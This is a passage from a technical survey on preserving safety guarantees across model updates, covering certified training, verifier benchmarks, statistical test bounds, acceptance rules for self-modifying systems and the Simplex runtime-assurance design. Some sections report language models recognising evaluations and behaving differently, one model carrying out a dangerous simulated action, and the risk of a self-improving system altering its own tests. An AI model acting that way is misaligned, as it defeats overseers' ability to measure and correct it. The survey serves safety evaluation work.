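The result is at least as high as the loss on any image in the box, so reducing it lowers an upper bound on the worst-case loss.

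Early in training the intervals are too wide to be useful. Gowal and colleagues, who introduced the method, therefore minimised κ times the ordinary loss plus (1 − κ) times the certified loss. They lowered κ from 1 to 0 while raising ε from 0, over hundreds of passes through the data. Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, found that changing κ gradually was crucial to the best results, although researchers after Gowal and colleagues had considered it unnecessary.

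Surprisingly, training with tighter bounds works less well. One explanation, cited in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma, 2026), is that tighter bounds make the loss discontinuous and harder to minimise.

### Adding adversarial examples

Interval training makes networks easy to verify but less accurate than adversarial training, which produces networks that are hard to verify. Adversarial training searches for a small change to each training image that raises the loss, then trains on the altered image. Melis and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 classifier this way. It was 88.67% accurate on ordinary images and 72.41% accurate under a strong attack, but α,β-CROWN could not verify any of the first ten images they tried within 1,000 seconds each.

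Newer methods combine the two. SABR, by Müller and colleagues, uses an attack to choose a much smaller box inside the permitted region, and propagates intervals from that box only. MTL-IBP, by De Palma and colleagues, adds the two losses:

L = (1 − α) · L_adv + α · L_cert

The true worst-case loss lies between L_adv, the loss on the worst image the attack found, and L_cert, the interval bound. If L_adv is 0.4, L_cert is 3.0 and α is 0.1, the combined loss is 0.66. The adversarial term trains the network to resist attacks without losing too much accuracy, and the certified term keeps the intervals narrow enough for a verifier to finish.

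Neither SABR's loss nor the combined loss is a true bound on the worst case. This doesn't weaken the guarantee, because a verifier still has to check the finished network.

Kaulen and colleagues tuned these methods with the same automated search and 300 trials for each. Their table of results covers CROWN-IBP as well, which mixes interval bounds with linear ones. Standard accuracy is the share of ordinary test images that the network classifies correctly. Certified accuracy is the share for which a verifier also proves that no permitted change alters the answer. Here ε = 2/255 lets each colour value move by two steps out of 255. For each method, these are the settings with the higher certified accuracy of the two that they list:

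| Method (CIFAR-10) | Standard, 2/255 | Certified, 2/255 | Standard, 8/255 | Certified, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 69.18% | 55.99% | 50.98% | 35.35% |
| CROWN-IBP | 76.33% | 60.94% | 52.47% | 34.41% |
| SABR | 80.15% | 64.44% | 54.93% | 34.96% |
| MTL-IBP | 79.87% | 64.54% | 54.18% | 35.27% |

At the smaller radius, the newer methods have better standard and certified accuracy. At the larger radius, years of work have raised standard accuracy by a few points but have not improved certified accuracy. The figures are also somewhat inflated because Kaulen and colleagues followed the field's habit of tuning on the test images. When they tuned on separate images instead, the results were worse.

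Deshmukh, Savin and Arya (2026) reach a different conclusion about CIFAR-10 in *Veriphi*. At a radius of 0.006, they verified 67% of images for an adversarially trained network and 1% for an interval-trained one. But they had trained the adversarial network against input changes four times as large as those used for the interval-trained one, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the training method.

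### Why better certified networks are harder to verify

Kaulen also built a benchmark for the 2026 verification contest, Challenging Certified Training, from six networks trained with MTL-IBP. He first ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test images per network with a limit of 1,000 seconds each. Ladner and colleagues give the results:

| Dataset and ε | Network | Standard accuracy | Certified accuracy | Timeouts |
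|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | normal | 83.54% | 66.04% | 658 |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | wide | 85.37% | 60.28% | 1,433 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | normal | 57.19% | 35.49% | 134 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | wide | 57.74% | 34.60% | 132 |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | normal | 41.21% | 27.81% | 236 |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | wide | 41.89% | 28.35% | 401 |

In total, 2,994 of the 60,000 checks timed out. Those checks alone took about 830 hours of running time and produced no answers.

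A timeout counts against certified accuracy, so the figure depends partly on the verifier. At 2/255, the timeouts leave it unclear whether the wide or the normal CIFAR-10 network is more robust. The wide network has lower certified accuracy, but if every timed-out image were safe, it would reach 74.6% and the normal one 72.6%.

The adversarial term explains much of the difficulty. It can make a network robust on an image without making the bounds tight enough to prove it. Kaulen and colleagues retrained networks with published settings and compared two cheap measurements. One was the share of images that CROWN, the linear-bound method on which α,β-CROWN builds, could prove without splitting into cases. The other was the share on which an attack failed to change a correct answer. The images in between need a more expensive analysis:

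| Method and ε (CIFAR-10) | Proved by CROWN | Survived the attack | In between |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBP, 2/255 | 53.2% | 57.5% | 4.3 points |
| SABR, 2/255 | 46.3% | 64.1% | 17.8 points |
| MTL-IBP, 2/255 | 50.1% | 68.8% | 18.7 points |
| IBP, 8/255 | 33.6% | 36.9% | 3.3 points |
| MTL-IBP, 8/255 | 32.3% | 38.1% | 5.7 points |

At 2/255, the newer methods have higher certified accuracy because of images that only branch and bound can verify. The gap is much smaller at 8/255, which is consistent with the small number of timeouts there.

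For the contest, Kaulen picked ten images per network, including three that had timed out and three that had taken between 100 and 1,000 seconds. α,β-CROWN settled 38 of the 60 instances, proving 27 and finding counterexamples for 11. SuperSimple, the basic entry that never splits, also found 11 counterexamples but proved none of the instances.

A developer who verifies one final network may accept a week of computation, but one who ships a new version every week cannot, and should care about how much a verifier can prove in the time available. By that measure, the older method, interval training, looks better than its reputation. CROWN alone proved the most images in the table for the interval-trained network at 2/255, although that network's standard accuracy was only 67%, compared with 80% for the other two.

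Kaulen and colleagues similarly argue that certified training should aim to produce networks that are quick to verify. On CIFAR-10, cutting the time limit from 1,000 to 100 seconds per image did not change how the methods compared. It reduced the total verification time for their MTL-IBP networks at a perturbation radius of 2/255 from 1,311 to 208 hours. That total covers about ten networks, so fully checking one version would still take roughly 20 hours.

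### Learning from a robust teacher

Melis and colleagues' method, AD-CERT, replaces the adversarial term with distillation, which trains a student network to imitate a teacher network. The teacher is trained adversarially. The student receives an attacked image and is trained to reproduce the probabilities that the teacher gave for the original image. The certified term stays the same as in MTL-IBP.

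The teacher's probabilities set a finite target for the gap between the student's scores. If the teacher gives one class 80% and another 10%, the student's score for the first should exceed its score for the second by ln 8, or about 2.1. With an ordinary label, the loss keeps falling as the gap grows, so training pushes the scores apart without limit. Melis and colleagues suggest that the finite target makes the loss smoother.

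On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, AD-CERT reached 79.21% standard and 65.08% certified accuracy, even though its teacher network could be certified on almost no images. At 8/255 it reached 53.69% and 35.84%. Its developers report the best certified accuracy of any method for ReLU networks in every setting they tested, but their comparison omits the tuned results from Kaulen and colleagues. On TinyImageNet, AD-CERT certified 28.19% of images and the tuned MTL-IBP certified 30.67%, with nearly equal standard accuracy. The contest's normal network at 2/255 also scored higher than AD-CERT on both measures. Distillation may still help, but tuning an older method better appears to have improved results at least as much.

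The choice of architecture can matter more than either. SortNet, whose design limits how fast its outputs can change, certifies 40.39% of CIFAR-10 images at a perturbation radius of 8/255.

### Training for checkability alone

Some methods aim only to shrink the verifier's search, without using a certified loss. ReLU stability training, by Xiao and colleagues, computes bounds for each neuron and penalises neurons whose bounds straddle zero. This leaves branch and bound fewer unstable neurons to split on. The bounds depend on the radius ε, so a network trained for one radius may be hard to verify at another.

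*Training Verification-Friendly Neural Networks via Neuron Behavior Consistency* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) describes a training method that doesn't compute bounds. The method searches near each training image for a second image on which the neurons behave as differently as possible, then trains the network so that they behave alike on both. Gradient descent can't minimise a count of the neurons that switch between active and inactive, so the method measures the angle between the two lists of neuron inputs in each layer. It gives more weight to layers with few neurons, because constraining the large middle layers reduces accuracy more.

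They tested a digit classifier with 1.9 million parameters, letting each pixel change by up to a fifth of its full range. Within two minutes per image, α,β-CROWN proved their network robust on 46.3% of images, compared with 1.5% for ReLU stability training and at most 2.3% for two kinds of adversarial training. Combining their method with ReLU stability training raised the figure to 88.5%, while standard accuracy fell from 99.3% to 98.8%.

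Their experiments didn't include certified training, which they consider slow and prone to numerical problems. Where certified training works, it seems to do better. With changes of up to 0.3, they proved at most 60.1% on any of their three digit-recognition networks, or about 79% when combined with ReLU stability training. Kaulen and colleagues certified 94% for changes of the same size with plain interval training, though on a different architecture and with a longer time limit.

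Pruning makes the network smaller. In *Verification of Neural Networks*, Guidotti, Leofante and colleagues (2020) compared two pruning methods, each followed by fine-tuning to recover accuracy. Weight pruning sets the smallest weights to zero. Neuron pruning trains the network with a penalty that pushes the scaling factors of unimportant neurons towards zero, then removes those neurons.

Without pruning, the complete verifiers of the time mostly failed to verify networks of 896 neurons within ten minutes. Neuron pruning helped every tool, and in some combinations it made all the test networks verifiable. Weight pruning helped only on small networks after around 90% of the weights were removed. A likely reason is that a neuron with fewer inputs can still be unstable, so the verifier may still have to split on it, while removing the neuron avoids the split entirely.

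All these methods change the network, and Duong and colleagues point out that the proof covers only the modified version. A developer who wants to keep an existing network has to rely on a verifier that finds stable neurons during its search, as Duong and colleagues' verifier does.

### Does checkability survive an update?

Fine-tuning can make a network easier to check. In one experiment, Liu and colleagues trained CIFAR-10 classifiers with the ordinary loss, then fine-tuned them for consistent neurons. Up to 80.1% of the largest classifier's neurons were stable, and the verifier succeeded on more images than after fine-tuning with the other methods.

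It is less clear what happens when a developer fine-tunes a certified network with the ordinary loss. The direct test would be to fine-tune the same certified network twice, with and without the certified term, and verify both, but the experiments above do not do this. Deshmukh and colleagues, for instance, trained every network from scratch and warn that fine-tuning might give different certification rates.

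Some loss seems likely. In the example at the start of this section, ordinary training could move the weights from 1 and 0 back to 3 and 2 without changing any output. Melis and colleagues trained a series of networks with less and less weight on the certified term. Certified accuracy rose at first, then fell sharply once the weight on that term became too small. Each network was trained separately, so these results don't show how quickly a network that already has tight bounds would lose them.

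A network trained to imitate a robust one can also lose robustness while appearing to improve on ordinary test images. When Melis and colleagues trained a student to match a robust teacher on unaltered images only, standard accuracy rose slightly, but accuracy under attack fell from 72.41% to 30.72% for perturbations of 2/255 and from 42.48% to 0.52% for perturbations of 8/255.

A small update may do little harm to how easily a network can be verified. Certified training widens the worst-case margin, so the weights can change more before a proof fails. The benefit of pruning neurons also partly survives fine-tuning, which can't restore the removed neurons but can make the remaining ones unstable.

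Keeping the certified term in the loss during every update is safer. Deshmukh and colleagues report that interval training takes about twice as long as ordinary training. Good settings may not carry over to new data, though. Kaulen and colleagues found that the balance between accuracy and provability depends on several interacting settings, including the training radius and warm-up length.

### Putting the verifier in the training loop

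For small controllers, verification is fast enough to run during training. The developer trains the network, runs the verifier, adds any counterexamples to the training data and repeats. If the verifier eventually completes a proof, the guarantee holds for the finished network.

Suppose a vehicle must stay within one metre of a line, and a network marks certain states as safe. The verifier must prove that every marked state is within the limit and that the vehicle never moves from a marked state to an unmarked one. It finds a marked state in which the vehicle is 0.9 metres from the line and moving away at 0.5 metres per second, so one second later it would be 1.4 metres away. Further training on this state can train the network to leave it unmarked, or the controller to turn back sooner.

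Cersyve, Yang and colleagues' toolset, trains safety certificates of this kind and includes a stage guided by the verifier. Its contest benchmark combines the certificate, the controller and a model of the system into one network with two to six inputs. The property must hold over the whole bounded state space, not just around one example. Each task has a pre-trained certificate and a fine-tuned one. Three tools solved all 12 instances and found that the property holds in six and fails in six. This would happen if every pre-trained certificate failed and every fine-tuned one passed, but the totals alone don't prove it.

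Shi, Hsieh and Zhang's CT-BaB combines certified training with branch and bound. Splitting the set of states into smaller boxes gives tighter bounds, so the training loss can be closer to the true worst case. The α,β-CROWN team used CT-BaB to train a controller for a simulated quadrotor together with a Lyapunov function, which assigns a number to each state. Proving that this number always falls as the system moves shows that the quadrotor settles at an equilibrium.

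The contest allowed less than half a minute on average for each of the quadrotor's 80 instances, so a developer could repeat such checks after every update. Old counterexamples are even faster to recheck, since each takes a single run of the network. A full check of one of the CIFAR-10 classifiers takes many hours, which is too long to run after every round of training.

The team replaced the quadrotor's equations of flight with a small ReLU network trained to approximate them, which kept the problem simple enough to verify. The proof therefore covers only the approximation, and applying it to the real quadrotor requires separate evidence that the quadrotor behaves like the network.

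## Statistical guarantees for models too large to prove

No verifier can handle a whole language model, but anyone who can run the model can test it on random inputs. Testing can show, at a stated level of confidence, that failures are rare among inputs drawn the same way as the test inputs, though not that they never happen. After an update, the developer gets a new bound on the failure rate by testing the new version, without needing an old proof.

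### How many samples a bound takes

Suppose a model fails on an unknown share p of inputs, and on a share q of n independent random test inputs. By Hoeffding's inequality, the probability that p exceeds q by more than ε is at most e^(−2nε²). If δ is the highest acceptable probability of such an error, the test needs

n = ln(1/δ) / (2ε²)

samples. To bound the failure rate within 0.01 with δ = 0.001, the developer needs 6.91/0.0002, or about 34,500 samples. If the model fails on 0.5% of them, the developer can report a failure rate of at most 1.5%.

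Extra confidence is cheap, since making δ ten times smaller adds only 11,500 samples. Precision is expensive, because halving ε quadruples the number.

The bound is tighter if the model passes every test. A model with failure rate p passes all n tests with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, so at the same δ, n tests without a failure rule out failure rates above about 6.9/n. For 34,500 tests, that limit is one failure in 5,000. Ruling out rates above one in a million takes 6.9 million tests without a failure, and at that rate a service with a hundred million requests a day could still fail a hundred times a day.

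The samples must be independent draws from the distribution in question. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues point out that this rules out any heuristic for picking the test points.

### Sharing the risk among versions

A developer who tests 1,000 versions at δ = 0.001 each should be prepared for about one false bound. The union bound says that the probability of at least one error is no more than the sum of the separate probabilities. To keep the total risk at 0.001, the developer can therefore allow each version 0.000001, which takes about 69,100 samples per version. A thousand times as many versions only doubles the sample size, and all of them can share the same 69,100 samples if nobody uses the results to design later versions. (A locally invariant domain avoids even this increase, because one test of the whole region covers every version inside it.)

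In *Continuous Integration of Machine Learning Models with ease.ml/ci*, Renggli, Karlaš and colleagues (2019) present a tool that uses these calculations to test each new model when developers submit it. They consider 30,000 to 60,000 labelled examples a month practical because two to four engineers can label that many in a day.

Comparing a new version with the old one takes fewer labels. Accuracy can change only on inputs where the two versions disagree, and finding those inputs takes no labels. If the versions disagree on at most 10% of inputs, about 2,200 labels are enough to measure the change in accuracy to within one percentage point, with δ = 0.0001. As with differential verification, the developer still needs a separate guarantee for the old version.

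### Choosing versions by their test scores

Developers usually use the test results to decide what to try next. The new version then depends on the test set, so the calculation above no longer applies.

In *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015), Dwork, Feldman and colleagues showed the problem on random data. They generated 10,000 training examples and 10,000 test examples, each with 10,000 random attributes and a random label, so no classifier could have a true accuracy above 50%. They then selected 500 attributes that seemed to predict the label in both sets and combined them into a classifier. It scored over 63% on the test set but about 50% on fresh data.

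The safest remedy is a fresh test set for every version. Renggli and colleagues give a cheaper one for cases in which the developer learns only whether each version passed. After H versions there are at most 2^H possible sequences of results, so the union bound can cover every version that the developer might have built in response. For 1,000 versions, with ε = 0.01 and a total risk of 0.001, the options compare as follows:

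| What the developer learns | Test data | Samples in total |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing until the end | one shared set | 69,100 |
| Pass or fail after each version | one shared set | 3.5 million |
| Everything | a fresh set for each version | 69.1 million |

They also suggest replacing the test set only after a version passes. Until then the developer has seen only failures, so only one sequence of results is possible, and each set needs only the smallest sample size. This works well when few versions pass.

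Thresholdout, a method by Dwork and colleagues, limits what the developer can learn from the test set. It compares each submitted version's training and test scores. If the two are close, it returns the training score, which reveals almost nothing about the test set. Otherwise it returns the test score with random noise added. The number of samples needed grows roughly with the square root of the number of times the scores disagree, and only logarithmically with the number of versions. A developer whose versions rarely overfit can therefore reuse one test set many times. For arbitrary adaptive questions, *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis* (2014) reports that square-root growth in the number of questions is nearly the best possible for any computationally efficient method.

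### Randomized smoothing

Sampling can also support a guarantee about every small change to an input. Randomized smoothing adds random Gaussian noise to an input many times, classifies each noisy copy and returns the most common answer. If the top class has a probability of at least p_A, which must be above one half, the answer can't change for any input within a distance of

R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p_A),

where σ is the standard deviation of the noise and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. With σ = 1 and p_A = 0.9, the radius is 1.28. The formula is a theorem, but p_A is an estimate from samples, so each certificate has a small chance of being wrong. The certificate also covers only the smoothed classifier, which has to run the network many times for each answer.

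*Incremental Randomized Smoothing Certification* (Ugare, Suresh and colleagues, 2023) reuses the old network's samples after an update. The method stores the random seeds and the old network's answers, runs the new network on the same noisy copies, and computes an upper bound ζ on how often the two networks disagree. The new radius is σ · Φ⁻¹(p_A − ζ). In the example, a ζ of 0.01 shrinks the radius only from 1.28 to 1.23.

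This saves time because rates near zero take fewer samples to estimate. In one comparison at equal precision, a rate of 5% took 41,500 samples to estimate and a rate of 50% took 216,900. For two large networks rounded to 8-bit integers, the average ζ was below 0.01.

The best speed-up was 4.1 times, on a CIFAR-10 network with 110 layers, where the time to certify 500 images fell from 2.91 hours to 0.71. On ImageNet, a much larger set of photographs, the time fell from 27.8 hours to 22.5 in one comparison. Average speed-ups ranged from 1.14 to 3.02 times across the other quantised networks, and from 0.87 (a slowdown) to 2.7 times for pruned networks. Ugare and colleagues didn't test fine-tuned networks, and an update that changes many answers would make ζ too large to be useful.

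### What harmless fine-tuning does to safety

Fine-tuning can weaken a language model's trained refusal of dangerous requests, even when the new data is harmless. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned two small models, Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral-7B, on two general instruction datasets without safety-related questions. They saved 150 versions and tested them on 440 unsafe requests. In every case, fine-tuning substantially increased the share of these requests that the models fulfilled. The increase was much smaller when they trained Llama on its own answers to the fine-tuning questions, which suggests that the new content causes most of the increase.

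Two versions of Llama trained with the same data and settings but different random seeds fulfilled 73% and 82% of the requests. Testing one version therefore provides little evidence about the next run of the same training recipe. Even if the requests had been drawn at random from real use, 440 samples would determine the failure rate only to within about 9 percentage points at δ = 0.001, by Hoeffding's bound.

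In *Lost in Refusal*, Nikkumbh, Kang and Pham (2026) ran a preregistered study of a multilingual model with 3.35 billion parameters. They fine-tuned it on 1,800 harmless examples in English, Korean and Chinese, with three random seeds. A second model, called a guard, then checked its answers to 291 harmful requests in each language. The guard flagged 5.2% of the Korean answers before fine-tuning and 17.9% after. The researchers detected no change in English, so a developer who retested only in English would have missed the problem. Leaving Korean out of the fine-tuning data didn't prevent the increase in Korean.

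"Not detected" is weak evidence of safety here because the 95% interval for English ranged from a fall of 1.8 points to a rise of 3.8, and English refusals fell by 5.3 points.

The guard also overestimated the damage. Three Korean speakers from outside the team read answers from one of the seeds without knowing which version had written them. They found rises of 6.0, 9.6 and 10.4 points, compared with the guard's 14.1. In earlier readings, one of the researchers had found no statistically detectable rise. After fine-tuning, the guard also flagged 5.5 points more of the Korean answers to harmless requests, so it was probably reacting partly to a change in style. A statistical bound on the guard's verdicts bounds harm only if those verdicts are correct, and taking more samples doesn't correct the guard's errors.

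*Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026) found that conclusions about the effect of fine-tuning can depend on the benchmark and on the model that judges the answers.

### When the test differs from real use

A bound on the failure rate holds only for the distribution that the samples came from. Suppose a model fails on half of all requests in some dialect and never fails otherwise. If the dialect makes up 1% of the test requests, the failure rate is 0.5%. If the model is deployed where the dialect makes up 20% of requests, the rate is 10%, although the model hasn't changed. An attacker can send only requests that fail.

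Evidence about an old system can sometimes support a claim about its replacement. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) describes a Bayesian method for this, which also covers moving a system to a new environment. The method requires evidence that the new system or environment is no worse than the old one, which is hard to get after fine-tuning.

Language models raise a further difficulty because they can often tell when they are being tested. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) trained simple classifiers on the internal activations of six models, and the classifiers distinguished test prompts from real ones better than chance for all six. It also describes an outside evaluator that declined to assess a leading model's alignment because the model mentioned being tested so often that the results seemed unreliable.

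It is less clear how much recognising a test changes a model's behaviour. *SayDo* (2026), which tests models that control simulated robots, found that DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24% of the episodes where its reasoning showed suspicion of a test, and in 39% of the others. The two groups may have contained different tasks, so suspicion may not have caused the difference. In one episode the model reasoned that refusal might be the desired response, then decided that the dangerous action probably was, and carried it out. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) cites stronger evidence, from experiments in which changing a model's internal representation of being tested changed how often it complied with harmful requests. But *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a study in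 which models that said they were being tested behaved much the same as usual.

If a model behaves better when it recognises a test, a larger test only gives a more precise estimate of its behaviour in tests. Sampling real requests would avoid this problem, but the developer would be measuring failures that had already reached users.

### Acceptance rules for systems that modify themselves

Some AI systems now propose changes to themselves and keep those that score higher on a test. Over many rounds, they adaptively reuse the test set with no person involved. A Gödel machine is a theoretical design that changes itself only after proving the change useful. *Statistical Gödel Machines* (Wu, Yin and colleagues, 2025) replaces this proof requirement with a statistical test.

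Each proposed version runs on the same fresh examples as the current one. One way to compare them works like a series of bets, starting with a stake of 1. The stake might grow by a quarter whenever only the new version is right and shrink by a quarter whenever only the old one is. If the new version is no better, the probability that the stake ever reaches 1/α is at most α, however often anyone checks. The system therefore accepts the new version if the stake reaches 1/α. With α = 0.025 the target is 40, which takes 17 wins without a loss, or more wins if there are losses.

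To limit the risk over the system's whole life, the k-th test uses significance level α = δ/(k(k + 1)). These levels sum to at most δ over any number of tests, so δ bounds the probability of ever accepting a change that isn't an improvement. With δ = 0.05, the first test uses 0.025 and the tenth uses about 0.00045.

Wu and colleagues tried the rule on a program that adjusts its own settings for numerical integration. When the program accepted any change that did better on eight sample tasks, 76.5% of 2,000 runs included at least one accepted change that was not an improvement. With the full rule, no runs did, but they took 8.9 times as many evaluations. A simpler rule that allowed every test a 5% risk also produced no errors and took slightly fewer evaluations than the full rule.

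They also ran two rounds of training on an image classifier. The first candidate gained 11.9 points on 25,000 test draws, and the system accepted it. The second had seemed 0.4 points better during development but showed no gain on new draws, so the system kept the old version. Each check took about half a minute, while training took about four hours. Such a check therefore needn't slow updates much where labelled data is plentiful.

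The shrinking allowances are a bigger obstacle. In one of Wu and colleagues' calculations, a test limited to 512 samples detected a modest improvement 28.7% of the time with an allowance of 5%, but only 4.6% with the tenth test's allowance. They also prove that if the strength of evidence from any one test is capped, the expected number of accepted updates is finite, even if the system runs forever. A system can therefore keep improving under such a rule only if its tests provide increasingly strong evidence.

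Gao, Qi and Cui (2026), in *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees*, relax the goal. Their rule, TRUST, limits the expected share of accepted updates that are seriously worse, instead of the chance of accepting even one bad update. They tested it on agents that rewrite their own prompts, memory and workflows over 30 rounds, with 200 validation examples. The table averages six combinations of model and task:

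| Rule | Accepted updates that were no improvement | Final gain, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Accept any higher score | 45.6% | 23.6 |
| PACE, a separate test for each update | 1.1% | 22.4 |
| TRUST | 2.8% | 24.8 |

Two versions of Wu and colleagues' rule accepted only three updates in total across all the runs. This is unsurprising, because with 200 examples their fixed-size Hoeffding test at α = 0.025 would require a 19-point lead. *PACE* (2026) gives no bound for the whole run and reports that a rule corrected to provide one sometimes missed real improvements entirely.

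TRUST's measured results are much better than its guarantee. With Gao and colleagues' settings, the theorem guarantees only that, on average, at most 30% of accepted updates lose 10 points or more. Smaller losses don't count as errors, so they can add up from one update to the next. Wu and colleagues note that earlier work on medical software studied this gradual decline as bio-creep. The theorem also relies on a correction for reused validation data, but Gao and colleagues have no method for determining its size.

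All these rules assume that the system can't alter the test, the data or the record of how much risk it has used. Wu and colleagues therefore keep all three in a protected layer, and a change to that layer needs its own justification. Their certificate also covers only average performance, not rare catastrophic losses. An update that raised a robot's success rate by two percentage points but made it crash once in 100,000 runs would very probably pass.

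## Leaving the improving component unverified: the Simplex design

All the methods so far require evidence about each new version of a component. The Simplex architecture, which Lui Sha and colleagues developed in the 1990s, needs no such evidence. Engineers verify a small, simple part of the system once, and that part keeps the system safe whatever the improving component does.

*Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (Sha, 2008) explains the idea with sorting. Suppose engineers have proved a slow bubble sort correct but can't verify a complicated faster program. They let the fast program rearrange the items, but not add, delete or alter any, and they set a time limit. They then check that the result is in order, which takes one pass through the list. If the fast program misses the time limit or fails the check, the bubble sort sorts the items instead.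 The output is therefore always correct, even if another program replaces the fast one.

A command to a machine is harder to check than a sorted list because often nobody can tell whether the command is right. Simplex therefore tests only whether a trusted controller could still keep the machine safe after the machine executes the command.

### Built for upgrades

Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi (1995), in *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems*, presented Simplex as a way to replace software in factories and defence systems while they run. Such systems often run copies of a program on several computers and use the majority output, which leads to what they call the upgrade paradox. If engineers upgrade one computer out of three, the other two outvote it and the upgrade has no effect. If they upgrade two and the new software has a bug, the system fails.

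Simplex lets one upgraded computer control a machine while the others monitor whether it keeps the machine within agreed limits. The new software first runs on live data while the system ignores its output, and it takes over once that output has settled. To demonstrate this, Sha and colleagues invited audiences to rewrite the software balancing an inverted pendulum, a pole that falls over unless a motor keeps correcting it. People could insert any bug into the application software, and Sha and colleagues report that these changes could improve the control but not degrade it.

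### Recoverable states and the switching rule

A Simplex system has three parts:

- The **advanced controller** normally runs the machine. It performs well, but nobody has verified it.
- The **baseline controller** is simpler and usually performs worse, but engineers have proved that it keeps the machine safe if it takes over in time.
- The **decision module** checks at regular intervals which of the two should be in control.

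Sha gives the Boeing 777 as a real example. Its normal controller is new and complex, while its secondary controller uses control laws from the Boeing 747, which had been in service for over 25 years. The normal controller should keep the aircraft within the range of conditions that the secondary one can handle.

To switch to the baseline in time, the decision module has to act while the machine is still in a recoverable state. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2022) describes a car two feet from a wall and moving towards it at 100 miles per hour. The car hasn't hit anything yet, but no controller can prevent the crash. A set R of states is recoverable if it contains no unsafe state and the machine never leaves R once the baseline takes over inside it.

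The switching rule allows a command only if every state it can lead to before the next check is recoverable. Otherwise the baseline takes over.

### A car approaching an obstacle

For example, a car that can accelerate or brake at up to 5 m/s² is travelling at 20 m/s towards a stationary obstacle, and the decision module checks the car every 0.1 seconds. The baseline brakes as hard as it can. It needs 40 metres to stop, by the formula in Fulton and Platzer's example, v²/(2b) for speed v and braking rate b. A state is recoverable if the obstacle is at least the stopping distance away.

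The advanced controller might accelerate until the next check, though, so the decision module has to allow for that:

1. In 0.1 seconds of full acceleration, the car covers 20 × 0.1 + ½ × 5 × 0.1² = 2.025 metres and reaches 20.5 m/s.
2. From 20.5 m/s, it needs 20.5²/10 = 42.025 metres to stop.
3. The total is 44.05 metres.

If the obstacle is closer than about 44 metres, the baseline has to take over. The extra 4 metres are needed because the check runs only ten times a second. With one check per second, the threshold would be 85 metres.

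This version of the rule assumes the worst command. If the module checks the command the advanced controller proposes, it can wait longer. If the controller proposes to hold the car's speed for the next 0.1 seconds, the car needs only 2 + 40 = 42 metres. In *Neural Simplex Architecture*, Phan, Grosu and colleagues list both options and a third, for machines whose response is uncertain, in which the module computes every state the machine might reach.

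### Why the proof survives any update

Suppose the machine is in a recoverable state at one check. If the decision module allows the proposed command, the switching rule ensures that the machine stays in a recoverable state through the next check. If the module rejects the command, the baseline takes over, and the definition of R ensures the same. This argument applies again to each later interval, so a machine that starts in a recoverable state never reaches an unsafe one.

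This proof doesn't depend on how the advanced controller chose its command, so developers can fine-tune the controller, compress it or replace it with a different kind of network without repairing the proof. Hobbs and colleagues say that runtime assurance in general lets engineers change the main controller without repeating the verification.

The main controller can even be a human pilot, whom nobody can verify, because engineers can verify the automatic maneuver that takes over in an emergency. In May 2016, a student pilot in an F-16 passed out in a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity, and the aircraft dropped from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds. Its automatic ground-collision system rolled the wings level and pulled up, recovering the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

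The proof does depend on the rest of the system. Sha lists three requirements: faults in the unverified software must not be able to corrupt the trusted parts, the trusted parts must run on time, and they must work correctly despite those faults. The proof also relies on a model of the machine. If a wet road limits braking to 4 m/s², a car 44.05 metres from the obstacle passes the check, accelerates for 0.1 seconds, then brakes and still hits the obstacle at about 9 m/s. Unlike a change to the advanced controller, a change to the machine requires engineers to redo the proof or adapt it, as Fulton and Platzer's verification-preserving model updates do.

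### The cost of switching early

Engineers usually can't compute the full recoverable set for a complicated machine, so they prove a smaller set safe and use that. The baseline then takes over in many situations where the advanced controller could have continued.

Unnecessary switches can also make people abandon the protection. The requirements for the F-16 system put "do no harm" and "do not interfere" ahead of preventing collisions. Hobbs and colleagues cite one pilot's view that pilots would probably turn the system off after a single false pull-up. To avoid this, researchers had pilots fly towards the ground and pull up when they felt they had to. The designers used the results to decide that the system should act only in the last 1.5 seconds before recovery became impossible.

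In *A Barrier Certificate-based Simplex Architecture with Application to Microgrids*, Damare, Roy and colleagues measured how early their system switches. Their microgrid, a small local power network, combined solar panels, a battery and a diesel generator. A neural controller regulated the solar panels' output voltage, which had to stay within 3% of its target.

Their recoverable set comes from a barrier certificate, a function h of the state that is negative in every unsafe state and can't fall below zero while the baseline is in control. Every 3.2 milliseconds, the decision module estimates what h will be at the next check and subtracts the largest possible error in that estimate. If the result isn't positive, the baseline takes over. The module also switches to the baseline if the state is so close to its operating limits that the error bound might not hold. Both tests are much faster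 than computing every reachable state.

To test this, Damare and colleagues used a deliberately bad controller that kept raising the voltage. In 100 runs, the module switched after 127.4 steps on average, and the voltage would have exceeded the limit after 130.2. The switch came about three steps, or 9 milliseconds, before the violation. They assumed a system without noise, with the battery either charging or discharging throughout. Allowing for noise would probably make the module switch earlier.

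### Retraining while the baseline is in charge

In the original Simplex design, once the advanced controller was switched off, it stayed off until somebody turned it back on. Phan and colleagues' version, Neural Simplex, retrains the neural controller while it is off and returns control to it automatically.

While the baseline runs the machine, the neural controller runs in shadow mode. It proposes a command at each step, and a simulation predicts where that command would have led. Training then penalises commands that would have left the recoverable set and rewards the others for good performance. The decision module returns control to the neural controller once the machine is far enough from the switching boundary, or once a simulation predicts that no new switch will be needed for a while. A mistake in this prediction can't make the machine unsafe, because the switching rule still applies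 to every command.

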